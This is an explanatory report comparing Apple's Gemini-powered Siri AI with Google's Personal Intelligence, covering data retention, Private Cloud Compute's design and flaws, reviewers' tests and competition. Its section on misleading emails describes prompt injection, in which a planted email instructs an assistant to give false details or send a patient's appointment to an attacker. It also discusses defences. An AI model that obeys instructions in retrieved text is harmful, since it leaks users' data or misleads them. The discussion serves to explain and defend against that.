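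Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, read a subset of saved chats to judge the answers and suggest better ones. They may see the same excerpts that Google uses for training, including a whole email if it is short. They don't see pictures from a user's Photos library unless the user sends feedback or Google is investigating abuse.

Before contractors see a chat, Google disconnects it from the user's account and takes steps to reduce the personal information in it. Google keeps the reviewed chat for up to three years. If the patient deletes the conversation about the clinic, any reviewed copy remains because it is no longer connected to their account.

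Google can still train on saved chats after the patient disconnects Gmail. Deleting them only prevents future training.

The community news site anoni.net checked Google's pages on 8 November, after updates in October, and found the main rules unchanged. Its article *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) also notes that Google's help pages do not distinguish between free and paying users, so a subscription doesn't appear to give users more privacy.

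Other people's data goes through the same process. A friend who emails the patient about the appointment has not opted in, but Gemini may use the friend's message to answer a question. Google acknowledges in its notice that it processes data about others this way. Siri also reads messages from people who never agreed to it, although Apple does not train on those messages.

### The request in Siri AI

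Siri finds the clinic's email in the index on the iPhone. If a model on the phone can answer the question, Apple receives nothing. Otherwise, the phone sends the question and the data it has selected to Private Cloud Compute (PCC).

Apple built PCC to meet five requirements:

- Stateless computation means that a server uses the patient's data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
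- Enforceable guarantees means that technical barriers, and not just company policy, have to protect the data.
- No privileged runtime access means that Apple's staff have no special login that would let them see the data, even to fix a fault.
- Non-targetability means that an attacker can't pick out one person's requests without attacking the whole system.
- Verifiable transparency means that outside researchers can check whether the servers run the software that Apple has published.

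A phone can't inspect a remote server, so it relies on attestation. When the server starts, trusted hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code. The hardware signs this fingerprint with a secret key. The phone checks the signature and the fingerprint, then encrypts the request so that only a server running approved software can open it.

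Google offers similar tools to other customers. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes an app that checks the server this way before sending it a prompt only that server can decrypt.

Attestation identifies the software running on a server but can't show that the software is safe. Approved software with a serious flaw could still pass the check, so it also matters that researchers can examine what Apple publishes.

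### How PCC hides who is asking

Encryption hides the question from the network, but Apple could still learn a lot if it knew which customer had sent it. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, describe how the system separates the two:

1. The phone proves to Apple's identity service that it may use PCC and receives a long-lived token.
2. It uses that token to obtain a batch of one-time tokens, which work like admission tickets.
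3. It encrypts the patient's request and attaches a one-time token.
4. A relay run by another company passes the request on. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the question.
5. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token without learning the phone's address.
6. A PCC server decrypts the request, produces the answer and deletes the data.

The relay therefore receives the request's origin, and the server receives its contents. Linking the two would require the relay's operator and Apple to share information, or an attacker to break into both the relay and the server.

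Apple uses blind signatures, which let it sign a token without seeing it. Otherwise, Apple could record which token it had given to which phone. In an example with very small numbers, Apple's public key is the pair 33 and 3, its secret key is 7, and all results are remainders after division by 33.

The phone wants Apple to sign the token 5. It picks a random number, 2, and calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. Apple receives the 7, raises it to the power of its secret key, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder, 28. The phone divides 28 by its random number and gets 14, which is Apple's signature on the original token. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.

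Apple signed a 7 and later sees a 5, and it can't match them without the random number. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the secret key from the public one.

### Moving part of PCC into Google's data centres

Until June 2026, PCC ran only on Apple-designed servers in Apple's own data centres. Apple then began to extend it to the Nvidia chips in Google's cloud that run Apple's most capable model. If the patient's question needs that model, the clinic's email may go to a Google data centre, where PCC's design has to stop Google from reading it.

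The basic protection is confidential computing, which isolates data and encrypts it during processing. A normal cloud server runs each customer's software in a virtual machine, and the software that manages those machines can inspect their memory. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that the new servers prevent this using features of Intel's processors and Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Google's Titan chip checks that each machine starts up with the right software.

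Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it does not rely on this alone, partly because of side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets indirectly, for example from how long a calculation takes. Apple therefore also applies its transparency and access rules to the surrounding software, including the layer that manages the virtual machines. Apple and Google wrote an open-source version of that layer for PCC.

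Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that belongs to PCC. Apple can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without being detected. This makes it harder for someone to add a tampered machine to the fleet unnoticed.

Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak user data if an attacker controlled them. A root of trust is hardware whose signature the system accepts as the starting point for verification. If an attacker stole one vendor's signing key and used it to authenticate a fake server, the other vendor's hardware should still reveal the fake.

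Apple also controls the software, and its devices accept only PCC software that Apple has approved. Google can turn off the machines or refuse to run them, but to read the clinic's email, it would have to defeat the hardware protections or get malicious software past Apple's checks.

These protections were not all in place at the start. Apple said in June that the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, but its announcement did not specify which ones would come later. Early testers may have sent requests to servers that lacked some of the protections. Siri AI came out on 14 September, and it is unclear whether Apple had finished the work by then or has since.

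InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple's own PCC servers would keep running alongside Google's and that the companies had not disclosed which of Google's regions were involved. Apple had promised an updated security guide later in the year. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, compared the guide's old and new contents pages and found many additions. None of the chapter titles mentions Google Cloud, though a more general chapter, such as the one on hardware integrity, may cover it.

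### What outside researchers found in PCC

Apple has given researchers more to examine than most cloud companies do. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a detailed guide, a version of the server software that people can run on their own computers, and rewards for reporting flaws. But Dittmar and colleagues point out that Apple publishes only part of the source code and that outsiders can't rebuild the finished software from it to confirm that the two match.

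They therefore took apart the software on Apple's devices and found a way to send PCC their own questions. The devices did use the protocol Apple describes. The researchers also found that answers did not depend on earlier requests. This fits Apple's claim that it stores nothing but can't prove the claim, because a server could keep a copy of a question without using it in later answers.

The token checks were looser than Apple's documentation suggested:

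- A one-time token worked between two and five times before PCC rejected it.
- PCC accepted tokens that the researchers had moved from one Mac to another, although Apple had said it checked that the two kinds of token belonged together.
- The servers did not check the signature on the long-lived token, even though the published code contains that check.
- Each one-time token came with an extra value, called a salt, that someone could use to link it to the long-lived token.

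The first three faults mainly help someone use PCC without permission, and don't give that person access to anyone's email. The salt matters more for privacy, because it could show that several requests came from the same device. Only the server that processes a request receives everything needed to link it to others, so an attacker would first have to compromise that server. That would already let the attacker read the request, but the salt would also help them build a profile of one user over time.

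Dittmar and colleagues told Apple about the faults before submitting their paper. Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

In the paper's tests, the phone or Mac produced automatic email previews itself and contacted PCC only when the user asked for a fuller summary. These results don't support the paper's more alarming claim that turning on Apple Intelligence sends all of a user's emails to PCC for summaries. The researchers also found no setting that would restrict Apple Intelligence to the device. They tested iOS 26.2 and macOS 15.5, so Siri AI may divide processing between the device and PCC differently.

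The accountants Ernst & Young examined a different part of the system for Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). They looked at how Apple provisioned PCC servers (prepared them for use) between May 2025 and April 2026. The period they examined ended before Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, and the researchers had finished their experiments in March, so neither study assessed how well the new servers protect data.

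### What PCC does not settle

Chung and Badhe (2026) argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that knowing where a computation happens doesn't tell us whether the assistant should have used the data. An assistant that runs entirely on a phone could combine a calendar entry with a medical email and put the result in a message to the user's employer. The user would lose privacy even though nobody had hacked the phone and no data had gone to an AI server.

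They rated four systems from 0 to 3 on how well public documents supported their privacy controls. Apple's PCC got 2 for memory and retention because Apple specifies that PCC does not keep requests. It got 1 each for limiting the data it uses, keeping different areas of a person's life apart, and accountability. They left its handling of tools and transfers undetermined. AICore, Google's on-device system for Android, did no better on any of the five.

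Both researchers work for Google, so they have an interest in how Apple's system looks. They disclose this, and their ratings do not favour Google. They also ran no tests themselves. On their scale, a score of 3 requires test evidence, so a low score can mean that Apple has published too little to earn a higher one.

The protections in Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) begin after the phone has put the request together. PCC can delete whatever it receives, but deletion doesn't prove that the phone needed to send the data. Researchers would have to test that by examining which items Siri selects for many different requests.

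They also found that PCC isn't strictly "stateless" in longer conversations, because some data remains after each answer. PCC keeps its working data in encrypted form to avoid processing the whole exchange again at each turn. The servers can't read this data between turns without a key from the user's device.

Google has a system closer to PCC, called Private AI Compute. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it powers transcription summaries and a feature called Magic Cue on Google's Pixel phones. In its technical description, Google says that an outside auditor has reviewed the design and that it plans to make the system easier for others to verify. Venkatachary doesn't mention Private AI Compute in the white paper on Personal Intelligence, and Google saves Gemini chats and shows some of them to reviewers. Both suggest that the Gemini app isn't sealed in the same way.

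Researchers can test some of Apple's claims, and have found faults by doing so. They have no comparable way to test Google's claim that it filters personal details out of chats before training. Google is open about what it keeps, but users have to trust its account of how it protects that data.

### When an email misleads the assistant

Privacy rules offer little protection if the assistant itself gives data to the wrong person. Anyone who knows the patient's email address can send a message that the assistant may later retrieve. The message could contain a false statement or an instruction to the assistant, perhaps in text the patient never notices.

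The risk arises because the user's question, the company's instructions and the retrieved emails all reach the model as tokens in the same context window. Unlike an ordinary program, which treats the text of an email as data, a model may treat a sentence in it as a request. Training can teach the model to give the company's instructions more weight than a stranger's email, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will tell them apart.

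Chung and Badhe give the example of a meeting agenda containing an instruction to send a confidential note to an outside address. Under their rule, an assistant must never add a recipient or widen an action because retrieved text tells it to. Software outside the model could enforce this by comparing the proposed message with the user's request and blocking the message if it adds a recipient.

The possible harm grows with what the assistant can do. If it can only answer questions, a planted email might cause it to give the patient a false phone number for the clinic. If it can also send messages or fill in web forms, the email might cause it to send the real appointment details to the attacker.

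In the white paper, Venkatachary writes that Google has worked to make Personal Intelligence more resistant to prompt injection, but gives no method or test results. In its privacy notice, Google warns that Gemini may unexpectedly make purchases or share data with third parties, and tells users to supervise its tasks closely. This leaves much of the responsibility with users, who may have delegated a task so that they wouldn't have to watch it.

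Apple relies partly on confirmations, such as the one Siri shows before sending a message. Chung and Badhe also say that Apple's developer tools for its on-device model have an instruction hierarchy, which ranks a developer's instructions above other text. They assessed the 2025 version of those tools, not Siri AI.

A confirmation helps only if the patient reads it before tapping. It wouldn't stop Siri from giving the false telephone number, because Siri doesn't need permission to answer a question. PCC wouldn't prevent this either, since a server can repeat false information from the planted email even if it runs exactly the software Apple approved and deletes everything afterwards.

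## What commentators claimed in January 2026 and what later tests showed

In January 2026, commentators compared Personal Intelligence with a version of Siri that nobody outside Apple could try. BGR and 9to5Mac made the most direct comparisons, but they worked from Google's announcement and reported no tests of Personal Intelligence. Since June, reviewers have used both assistants side by side, and their results support some of the January claims and complicate others.

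### What the commentators argued

BGR made the boldest claim in its headline, *Gemini's New Personal Intelligence Gives Android The Assistant iPhone Keeps Promising*. It argued that Google now had an assistant its rivals couldn't offer, while Apple's similar, postponed upgrade to Siri was still at least a few months away.

Its evidence was Google's white paper and Woodward's blog post. Besides the minivan, Woodward described planning a family spring break, for which the Gemini app suggested an overnight train and board games for the journey. Woodward, a Google vice president, chose these stories to launch a product, so they show what Personal Intelligence can do but not how often it works.

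Ben Lovejoy argued in 9to5Mac's *Gemini Personal Intelligence previews what we can expect from the new Siri* that Google had in effect released a "working preview" of Siri. Google's feature resembled the personalized Siri that Apple had presented at its 2024 conference and in the iPhone 16 advertisement it later withdrew. Apple had also confirmed that week that Gemini models would power the new Siri. Lovejoy told readers to look at Google's feature and imagine Apple running everything instead.

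A day later, in 9to5Mac's *Even with Google's help, we should still expect plenty of New Siri glitches*, Lovejoy borrowed John Gruber's four-point scale for how real an announced product is. Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, had criticised Apple over the delay. At level 0, which he calls vaporware, a company says features exist but can't or won't demonstrate them, even with its own staff following a script on prepared devices. Gruber had put the personalized Siri at this level in 2025. Lovejoy put Personal Intelligence at level 3, a beta that people can try in the real world.

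By that standard, Siri reached level 3 on 8 June, when Apple gave developers a version to test. The scale is good for identifying when a company is advertising something it doesn't have, but it doesn't help in choosing between two existing products, because an excellent beta and an unreliable one both count as level 3. Apple and Google both still called their products betas in September.

Lovejoy quoted Google's warnings about inaccurate and over-personalised answers and expected the new Siri to have the same problems. He also doubted that in 2026 or 2027 he would be able to trust Siri to carry out a set of instructions, as he would a human assistant.

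Android Authority's *Siri is getting Gemini superpowers, and that could be awful for Android* was more pessimistic about Google's phone business. It argued that Siri's weakness had been Android's biggest unspoken advantage, and that Google might now be removing it. This view and BGR's view that Google had strengthened Android that month could both be right, since Google had released its own assistant feature and agreed to help with Apple's in the same week.

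### Google's head start

Google did deliver first. Its paying subscribers in the United States got Personal Intelligence in January, eight months before Apple released Siri AI, and BGR noted that the launch was limited to them. Free users there got it in March, six months before Siri AI. Neither product was available in the European Union when Siri AI came out. People with older iPhones gained the most from Google's version, because they can use the Gemini app or website but can't run Siri AI.

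BGR's headline presented this as a win for Android, but the article noted that Personal Intelligence also ran on the iPhone and the web. An iPhone owner with the right subscription could use it as soon as an Android owner could. Google's demonstrations did focus on Android phones, which gave BGR a reason for its emphasis. But an assistant that runs on both platforms gives Android an advantage only if it works better there, for example because it is easier to open or can do more in other apps.

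Jason Cipriani's experience in TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* suggests that Android hadn't gained much of that advantage by early September. On a Pixel 10 Pro XL, one of Google's own phones, the search bar on the home screen opened Google Search instead of the Gemini app. Cipriani set the power button to open Gemini, but kept getting a pop-up that required another tap to turn on the microphone. On an iPhone 17 Pro Max, the swipe that used to open Spotlight now opened Siri, so Cipriani started using it without having to learn anything.

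Cipriani had spent the first six weeks of the beta typing questions to Siri on a Mac and two iPads, often giving Gemini the same prompt. At first, Siri was hard to trust without a model menu because Cipriani, a daily Gemini user, was used to picking a stronger model for harder questions. Later, the lack of a menu became what Cipriani liked most. The article gives no scores and describes no request that needed personal data, so it is good evidence of how easy the two assistants are to use but almost no evidence of which is better at finding a friend's message.

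Since September, Apple's assistant has been the only one of the two limited to one kind of phone, which is closer to what Android Authority feared than to what BGR announced.

### Was it a preview of Siri?

Lovejoy got several things right. He expected Siri to draw on Mail, Calendar, Photos and Notes, and to run either on the device or on Private Cloud Compute, and it does. People also ask it for much the same things Google advertised, such as a number from an old email or photo.

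But he didn't mention Messages, which became one of the biggest differences between the products. Google's feature also gave little indication of how Siri would use the screen or act inside apps.

Lovejoy also wrote that Apple now only had to tweak Google's existing Gemini models. Apple instead presented five models under its own name, and only the largest seems likely to be a version of Gemini.

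9to5Mac continued to treat Google's products as a guide to Apple's. Its article *Here are some smart AI features we can expect from the Gemini-powered new Siri* again called Personal Intelligence a first glimpse of Siri and listed more features that Google had shown at an event. This reasoning is flawed because the deal didn't include Google's search tools or the data Google holds, and features of the Gemini app depend on both.

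A good preview would also have helped people predict Siri's faults. Google mostly warned that Gemini might read too much into what it found, such as by wrongly assuming that a parent loves golf. But the Siri errors that reviewers describe are mostly failures to find something or to reach the app that has it. The difference may come partly from what reviewers asked. Finding a hotel membership number requires little guessing about someone's tastes, and few reviewers asked Siri to plan a holiday, which would require more.

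### Two days with both assistants

The most useful direct comparison so far is Android Authority's *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (16 June 2026). The reviewer installed the first developer beta of iOS 27 and gave both assistants the same everyday tasks.

The first task was almost the same as the restaurant question. An acquaintance had recommended a restaurant by text message, and the assistant had to find the name, check whether the place would be open that weekend and arrange lunch there. On the first try, Siri found the message, looked up the hours on the web and, after a follow-up request, wrote an email that was ready to send.

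Gemini didn't find the message, although the reviewer had turned on its connection to Messages. It then failed, despite several attempts, to find a lunch invitation that the reviewer had emailed as a test. It easily found the opening hours, which are public. It also wrote the email, but put the text in the chat instead of a draft. The reviewer spent about five minutes on all this.

The other tasks produced more mixed results:

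| Task | Siri AI | Gemini | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the restaurant and arrange lunch | Worked on the first try | Found neither the message nor the email | Siri AI |
| Plan the day from personal data | Used several emails and the lunch plan | Found nothing in the inbox | Siri AI |
| Explain an email on the screen | Short summary | Longer summary, similar content | Tie |
| Write an article in the reviewer's style | Decent but "clinical" | Somewhat closer to the reviewer's style | Gemini, slightly |
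| Follow a spoken conversation that keeps changing subject | Accurate, brief | Accurate | Tie |
| Make a picture of the reviewer in Tokyo | Inconsistent, with an office block behind | Better likeness | Gemini |
| Continue a chat on another device | Apple devices only | Any device with a browser | Not scored |

Siri won the two tasks that depended on finding personal information. Its plan for the day included not only appointments but also overdue tasks from an email sent by Asana, a project management service. It also suggested replying to an invitation to a watch collectors' meeting and going out for lunch, since it was nearly lunchtime.

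But I doubt this shows how well Personal Intelligence searches. The assistant found nothing in the inbox, in two different tasks and over several attempts, so it may not have been connected to the inbox at all. An ordinary retrieval error would be more like ranking the wrong email first. Personal Intelligence is off by default, and the reviewer doesn't say whether it was on. The reviewer refers to Google Workspace "extensions", which could mean the older connections.

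The writing task suggests otherwise. The reviewer credited Gemini's better article to "personal intelligence" drawing on years of work in Gmail and Google Drive, so they evidently believed it could read both. Even the older connections should have found a single email. The failure could therefore reflect a setup problem, a temporary fault or a real weakness. If an experienced reviewer did miss a setting, that would also count against Google's product, but for its setup rather than its ability to find emails.

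The text message raises a similar doubt, because the reviewer ran the assistants on two phones and the review doesn't establish that both had received the message. If only the iPhone had it, Gemini could not have found it.

Siri also had disadvantages. It was an early beta, and some settings, such as the voice sliders, did not work yet. According to *Siri AI Hands On*, another tester's phone took more than a week to finish indexing, so a 48-hour test could easily have started before indexing was complete. Siri still did well, perhaps because the items it needed were recent.

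The plan-the-day task copied one by Joanna Stern, a technology journalist who tested Siri AI on video. 9to5Mac quoted the remark that "AI is only as good as the data it has", along with the admission that Siri made switching to Apple Mail tempting. Where a person's data is stored affects every comparison of the two assistants. Someone who mostly uses Messages and Apple Mail will get more out of Siri, and someone who has spent ten years in Gmail, Drive and YouTube will get more out of Gemini, even if both assistants search equally well.

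### Other tests of the beta

Four days after Android Authority's comparison, John Velasco of Tom's Guide reached nearly the opposite verdict. After a week with the beta, he concluded that Siri AI was "nowhere near as robust, versatile, or capable as Google Gemini".

The two reviewers reached different verdicts but agreed on some points. Velasco also praised Siri's awareness of context and its integration with the phone. In one test, described in Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI*, Siri read one of Velasco's electric car reviews, extracted the efficiency results for an Audi and compared them with those for a Lucid. All the figures were accurate. But Siri often stumbled on follow-up questions, and Velasco found that it could act only in Apple's own apps.

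That last complaint explains much of the disagreement. Android Authority gave most weight to finding things in messages and email, where Siri already had what it needed, while Velasco gave more to the range of tasks an assistant can do. In June, hardly any developers had connected their apps to the new Siri, so it was bound to look limited. Velasco pointed out that Samsung's Cross App Actions had started with the same restriction a year earlier.

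Cult of Mac (2026) tested whether Apple's demonstrations would work for someone outside the company. Within about a week, its reviewer had used a beta to repeat the main examples from the June keynote with their own messages and data. In nearly all the tests, Siri did as well as it had for Apple. This answers the complaint behind Gruber's scale more directly than any comparison with Gemini could, because nobody outside Apple could reproduce the video it showed in 2024. Still, companies choose examples that work, so success with these is weak evidence of how Siri would handle less favourable requests.

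Techlicious compared the new Siri with the old one for a couple of weeks. The reviewer asked Siri to turn on a 7.30 alarm, then asked what other alarms there were around that time. Siri named two, at 7.33 and 7.36, and turned them on when the reviewer said to turn those on as well. Velasco had trouble with this kind of follow-up, but this example was much easier because the alarms were all in one app and "those" could hardly have meant anything else. The beta couldn't reach the reviewer's call history or older reminders.

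Some comparisons involved little testing. eWeek's *Apple's Siri AI vs Google's Gemini* judged the assistants on how useful they "appear" for everyday tasks. It suggested Siri for tasks that start on an Apple device and Gemini for those that start with a question, a document or an email. That advice is reasonable in general, but Android Authority found the opposite for email when it tested the assistants.

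### David Pogue's 125 requests

The technology writer David Pogue ran the largest set of tests on the released version, giving Siri AI 125 requests in the week it came out. The requests ranged from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?"

David Pogue had used the beta all summer and was already enthusiastic. In the passage quoted in Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), he wrote that he wanted to see how often Siri got things right, which suggested that he would report a success rate. His verdict was "It's *so* much better than you think." Jason Snell, who writes Six Colors, described the results as including some surprising successes and a few failures. Neither summary includes a count. *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) presents the requests as a list of abilities, which is generous because Siri failed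 some of them.

Snell noticed that many of the failures involved apps that Siri couldn't connect to, including Apple's own Health app. This fits Apple's design, since none of its schemas for Siri covers health data. A better model wouldn't fix that kind of failure.

Pogue published a more detailed record on 28 September. Pogue (2026), in *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, went through the requests he had made on a trip from New York to a festival in Austin, Texas. Twelve of the first fourteen gave him what he wanted. Seven of the fourteen asked Siri to find something in his own data:

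| What Pogue asked for | Result |
|---|---|
| The time of his flight | Correct |
| His hotel membership number | Found |
| An email about his wife's festival registration | Found |
| A photo of him with Tim Cook | Not found |
| Photos of him at Apple Park | Found |
| The barbecue restaurant from their last visit to Austin | Named, from his photos |
| What his interviewer had done at CNN | Found in an email |

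The barbecue request is the most impressive. It is a version of the restaurant question in which nobody had written the name down for Pogue, and Siri worked it out from photos of the previous trip. He called this "nuts" and later found the picture.

Siri couldn't find the photo of Tim Cook because Pogue had never labelled Cook's face in his photo library. Google's version depends on similar labels. When Pogue asked for photos taken at Apple Park, he got them immediately, probably because a photo's location data can identify the place without a label.

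The other failure did not involve personal data. Pogue asked Siri for the closest food of any kind, and it sent him to a vending machine about 450 feet away, inside a locked federal building.

Six out of seven is a success rate of 86%. It is tempting to set this beside the two-thirds to 80% that Robby Walker gave Apple's staff in March 2025, a failure rate that Willison considered unacceptable in a consumer product. But seven requests are too few to show an improvement. If Siri got each request right with probability p, and one result didn't affect the next, the chance of at least six successes in seven would be

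7 × p⁶ × (1 − p) + p⁷

For p = 2/3 this is about 26%, and for p = 0.8 it is about 58%, so even the Siri that Apple refused to release would have had a fair chance of a day this good. Pogue also chose a hectic day to show readers Siri's potential. He had largely stopped opening apps, which is perhaps better evidence, since people don't usually keep up such a habit with an assistant that fails a third of the time.

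### What regular users noticed after the release

Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, agreed with Pogue in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal* (Heer, 2026) but found that Siri now took several seconds to pause audio. He thought this should be instant and remembered the old Siri being at least a little faster.

The podcaster podfeet (2026) kept notes through October in *Siri Successes and Failures*. While recording a video about the app Blip, podfeet vaguely remembered donating to it and asked Siri. Within a second or two, Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to donate.

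This search was probably harder than Android Authority's because both items were more than a year old and it needed two apps. Techlicious had found that the beta couldn't reach older reminders. Apple may have fixed this before the release, or the two testers' phones may have behaved differently.

On long walks, however, the podfeet blogger found the new Siri "very hit or miss" at tasks they had relied on it for. Heer's complaint was also about an old, simple task. A command such as "pause" needs no language model. If the rebuilt Siri sends it through the same system that interprets complicated requests, the command has more steps at which it can fail. Apple hasn't given this as the reason, so it is only a guess.

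### Weaker models, better connected

Federico Viticci of MacStories wrote the most detailed criticism of Siri's models. For the first couple of weeks of the beta, he tried to replace Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with Siri AI, and it went badly. In *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy* (Viticci, July 2026), he concluded that the experiment had been a mistake, that Apple had not built an agent, and that anyone who expected Siri to do long research tasks would be disappointed.

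He still thought Apple's models felt two years old. RedShark News' *Siri AI reaction* was more favorable, summarizing tests by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman under the heading "Now only six months behind". Both figures are informal estimates, and the size of the gap depends heavily on whether one is judging the models or the whole product.

Viticci found Siri AI "dramatically better" than the old Siri. It understood more complicated requests, such as a single command to set several timers. He argued that ChatGPT and Claude are extremely intelligent inside their own apps, while Siri is intelligent enough for routine tasks across the whole device. Someone who wants to find a message and reply to it needs an assistant that can access the message more than one that can write software.

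He also reported that Siri didn't yet work with other companies' apps and that he ran into technical problems throughout the beta. *Siri AI Beta* (2026), a collection of reactions from July, includes his complaints about inconsistent behaviour and errors that Siri didn't explain.

By September, Viticci's opinion of Siri had improved more than his opinion of its models. In his review of iOS 27, he called Siri AI "a breath of fresh air" but still found its models subpar and couldn't see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. He also asked whether Siri was only passable because Apple lets it use parts of the phone that other companies' assistants can't.

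That question is hard to answer from reviews, because nobody outside Apple can try a different model in Siri's place. Android Authority's results are at least consistent with Viticci's suspicion. Siri won when the task depended on access to the phone's contents, while Gemini did better when access mattered less, as in writing and making pictures. But Viticci was comparing Siri with ChatGPT, Claude and coding agents, not with Personal Intelligence, which has its own privileged access to a user's Google data. His verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Siri or Personal Intelligence is better at using personal context.

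### No controlled comparison yet

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of Siri AI and Personal Intelligence. People used to run such tests on voice assistants. In 2018, the investment firm Loup Ventures asked Siri, Google Assistant, Amazon's Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana 800 questions each on a smartphone. According to MacRumors (2018), Siri understood 99% of them and answered 78.5% correctly, up from 66.1% in a similar test the year before.

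The number of questions matters because of chance. For a success rate p measured on n requests, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 800 questions and a rate of 78.5%, the margin of error is just under 3 percentage points, so Siri's gain of more than 12 points was almost certainly real. The margin would be 7 points with 125 requests and a rate of 80%, and roughly 25 points with only ten requests. That is the problem with comparisons like *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini the same 10 questions* (Grabham, 2026). Giving both assistants identical questions is fair, but one lucky answer changes the score by 10 points.

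If one assistant succeeded 80% of the time and the other 85%, a tester would need to give each about 900 separate requests to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Giving both the same requests would reduce that number, because requests that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. With either method, a single reviewer is unlikely to run enough requests in a week.

Personal data makes the test even harder. Loup Ventures could ask every assistant the same questions, but the answer to "When does my flight land?" depends on who is asking, and only that person knows whether it is right. Testers would have to invent a person with several years of emails, photos and appointments, and write questions whose answers they had planted in that data. They would also have to confirm that Personal Intelligence was on and that both assistants had finished indexing, and repeat each request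 because a language model can succeed once and fail the next time.

They would also have to repeat the whole test fairly often. Google has replaced the models in the Gemini app since June, and Apple was still improving its own before the September release, so even a careful comparison from the summer would now describe older versions of both products.

Testers would also have to decide what data makes for a fair comparison. If they put everything in email and photos, which both assistants can search, they would learn which one retrieves and reasons better. If they spread the data as people do, with some in text messages and some in a YouTube history, they would learn which one is more useful to a person with that mix of data. Loup Ventures faced a milder version of this problem in 2018, when it said it was "not worthwhile to compare" its smartphone results with its smart speaker results because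 people use the two so differently.

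## What the deal means for competition among assistants

To find the restaurant a friend recommended and book a table there, an assistant needs a capable model, access to the friend's message, an easy-to-reach place on the phone, and permission to act in a booking app. Companies compete for all four, and having more of one rarely makes up for lacking another. For example, even the best model can't name the restaurant without access to the message.

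Google's deal with Apple covers the model. Apple kept control of the other three on the iPhone, while Google already had strong control of all four on Android.

### Who controls each input

| Input | iPhone | Android phone with Google's apps |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Apple, with Google's help | Google |
| Personal data | Apple for data on the phone, Google for Gmail and other Google accounts | Google for its own accounts and, through Android, much of what is on the phone |
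| Place on the device | Apple | Google, with phone makers such as Samsung |
| Right to act in apps | Apple and each app's developer | Google and each app's developer |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear in the table, although both make strong models. Their assistants run as ordinary apps, so they can do only what Apple and Google allow apps to do. The Brussels economics think tank Bruegel (2026) says they depend on Apple and Google in this way because people generally carry and use only one mobile device. Someone can try three chatbots in an afternoon but is unlikely to buy a second phone for a better assistant.

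The model is therefore the easiest of the four inputs to replace. Apple considered three outside suppliers for it, but an AI company that wants to reach iPhone owners through the operating system has to deal with Apple.

On Android, Google's assistant has a similar advantage. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, features such as waking an assistant by voice or letting it act in other apps are "almost exclusively available to Gemini". Phone makers have some influence because they can preinstall other assistants and choose the default apps.

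### What Google and Apple gain and risk

Google now competes with Siri, an assistant it helped to build. Google wants iPhone owners to use the Gemini app, where it can sell them subscriptions and train its models on their saved chats. As Siri improves, they have less reason to open that app.

But refusing Apple might not have protected the Gemini app, because Anthropic or OpenAI could have supplied the model instead and Siri would have improved anyway. Google also kept its search engine and the data in users' accounts out of the deal, so it did not give Apple the parts of its assistant that are hardest to copy.

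Apple's reported fee of $1 billion a year is small for Google. It would be about 0.4% of Google's 2023 advertising revenue, which PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts at about $238 billion.

*Apple will use Google Gemini to power Siri* (Nusca, 2026) compares the arrangement to the one that made Google the default search engine on the first iPhone. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows how the two deals differ. Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year for its place in search, over 20 times what Apple reportedly pays for Gemini. The search deal puts Google's results and ads in front of iPhone owners, whereas Siri gives them answers under Apple's name, and Private Cloud Compute is designed to stop Google from reading their questions.

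Google also risks drawing people away from its own search engine by helping to train the model behind Siri. If people ask Siri for a restaurant's opening hours instead of typing the question into Safari, Google loses a search and the chance to show an ad beside it.

The deal gave Apple time to improve its own AI, as Nusca points out, without giving up Siri's place on the phone. It also made Apple somewhat dependent on Google. PPC Land warned in January that building on Google's technology could make it expensive for Apple to switch suppliers.

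The cost to Apple of replacing Google would depend on the model. If the contract ended, the models already on people's phones could technically keep working, though the undisclosed terms might restrict their use. Apple could train their successors on the outputs of another company's model. AFM 3 Cloud Pro would be harder to replace, because it runs in Google's data centres and may be a version of Gemini. Apple therefore depends on Google most for requests that are too difficult for its other models.

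### Validation or concentrated power

Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, called the deal a "major validation moment for Google" (Liedtke, 2026, *‘Apple Intelligence,’ powered by Gemini, marks a ‘major validation moment for Google’*). Apple, which is known for building its own technology, had compared the available models and chosen Google's.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, passed a market value of $4 trillion for the first time on the day of the announcement. The deal alone does not explain this, because Alphabet's shares had already risen sharply since September 2025, when a US judge declined to break up the company. Nusca reported that both companies' shares rose only slightly on the news, so investors seem to have seen the deal as good for both companies but not decisive for either.

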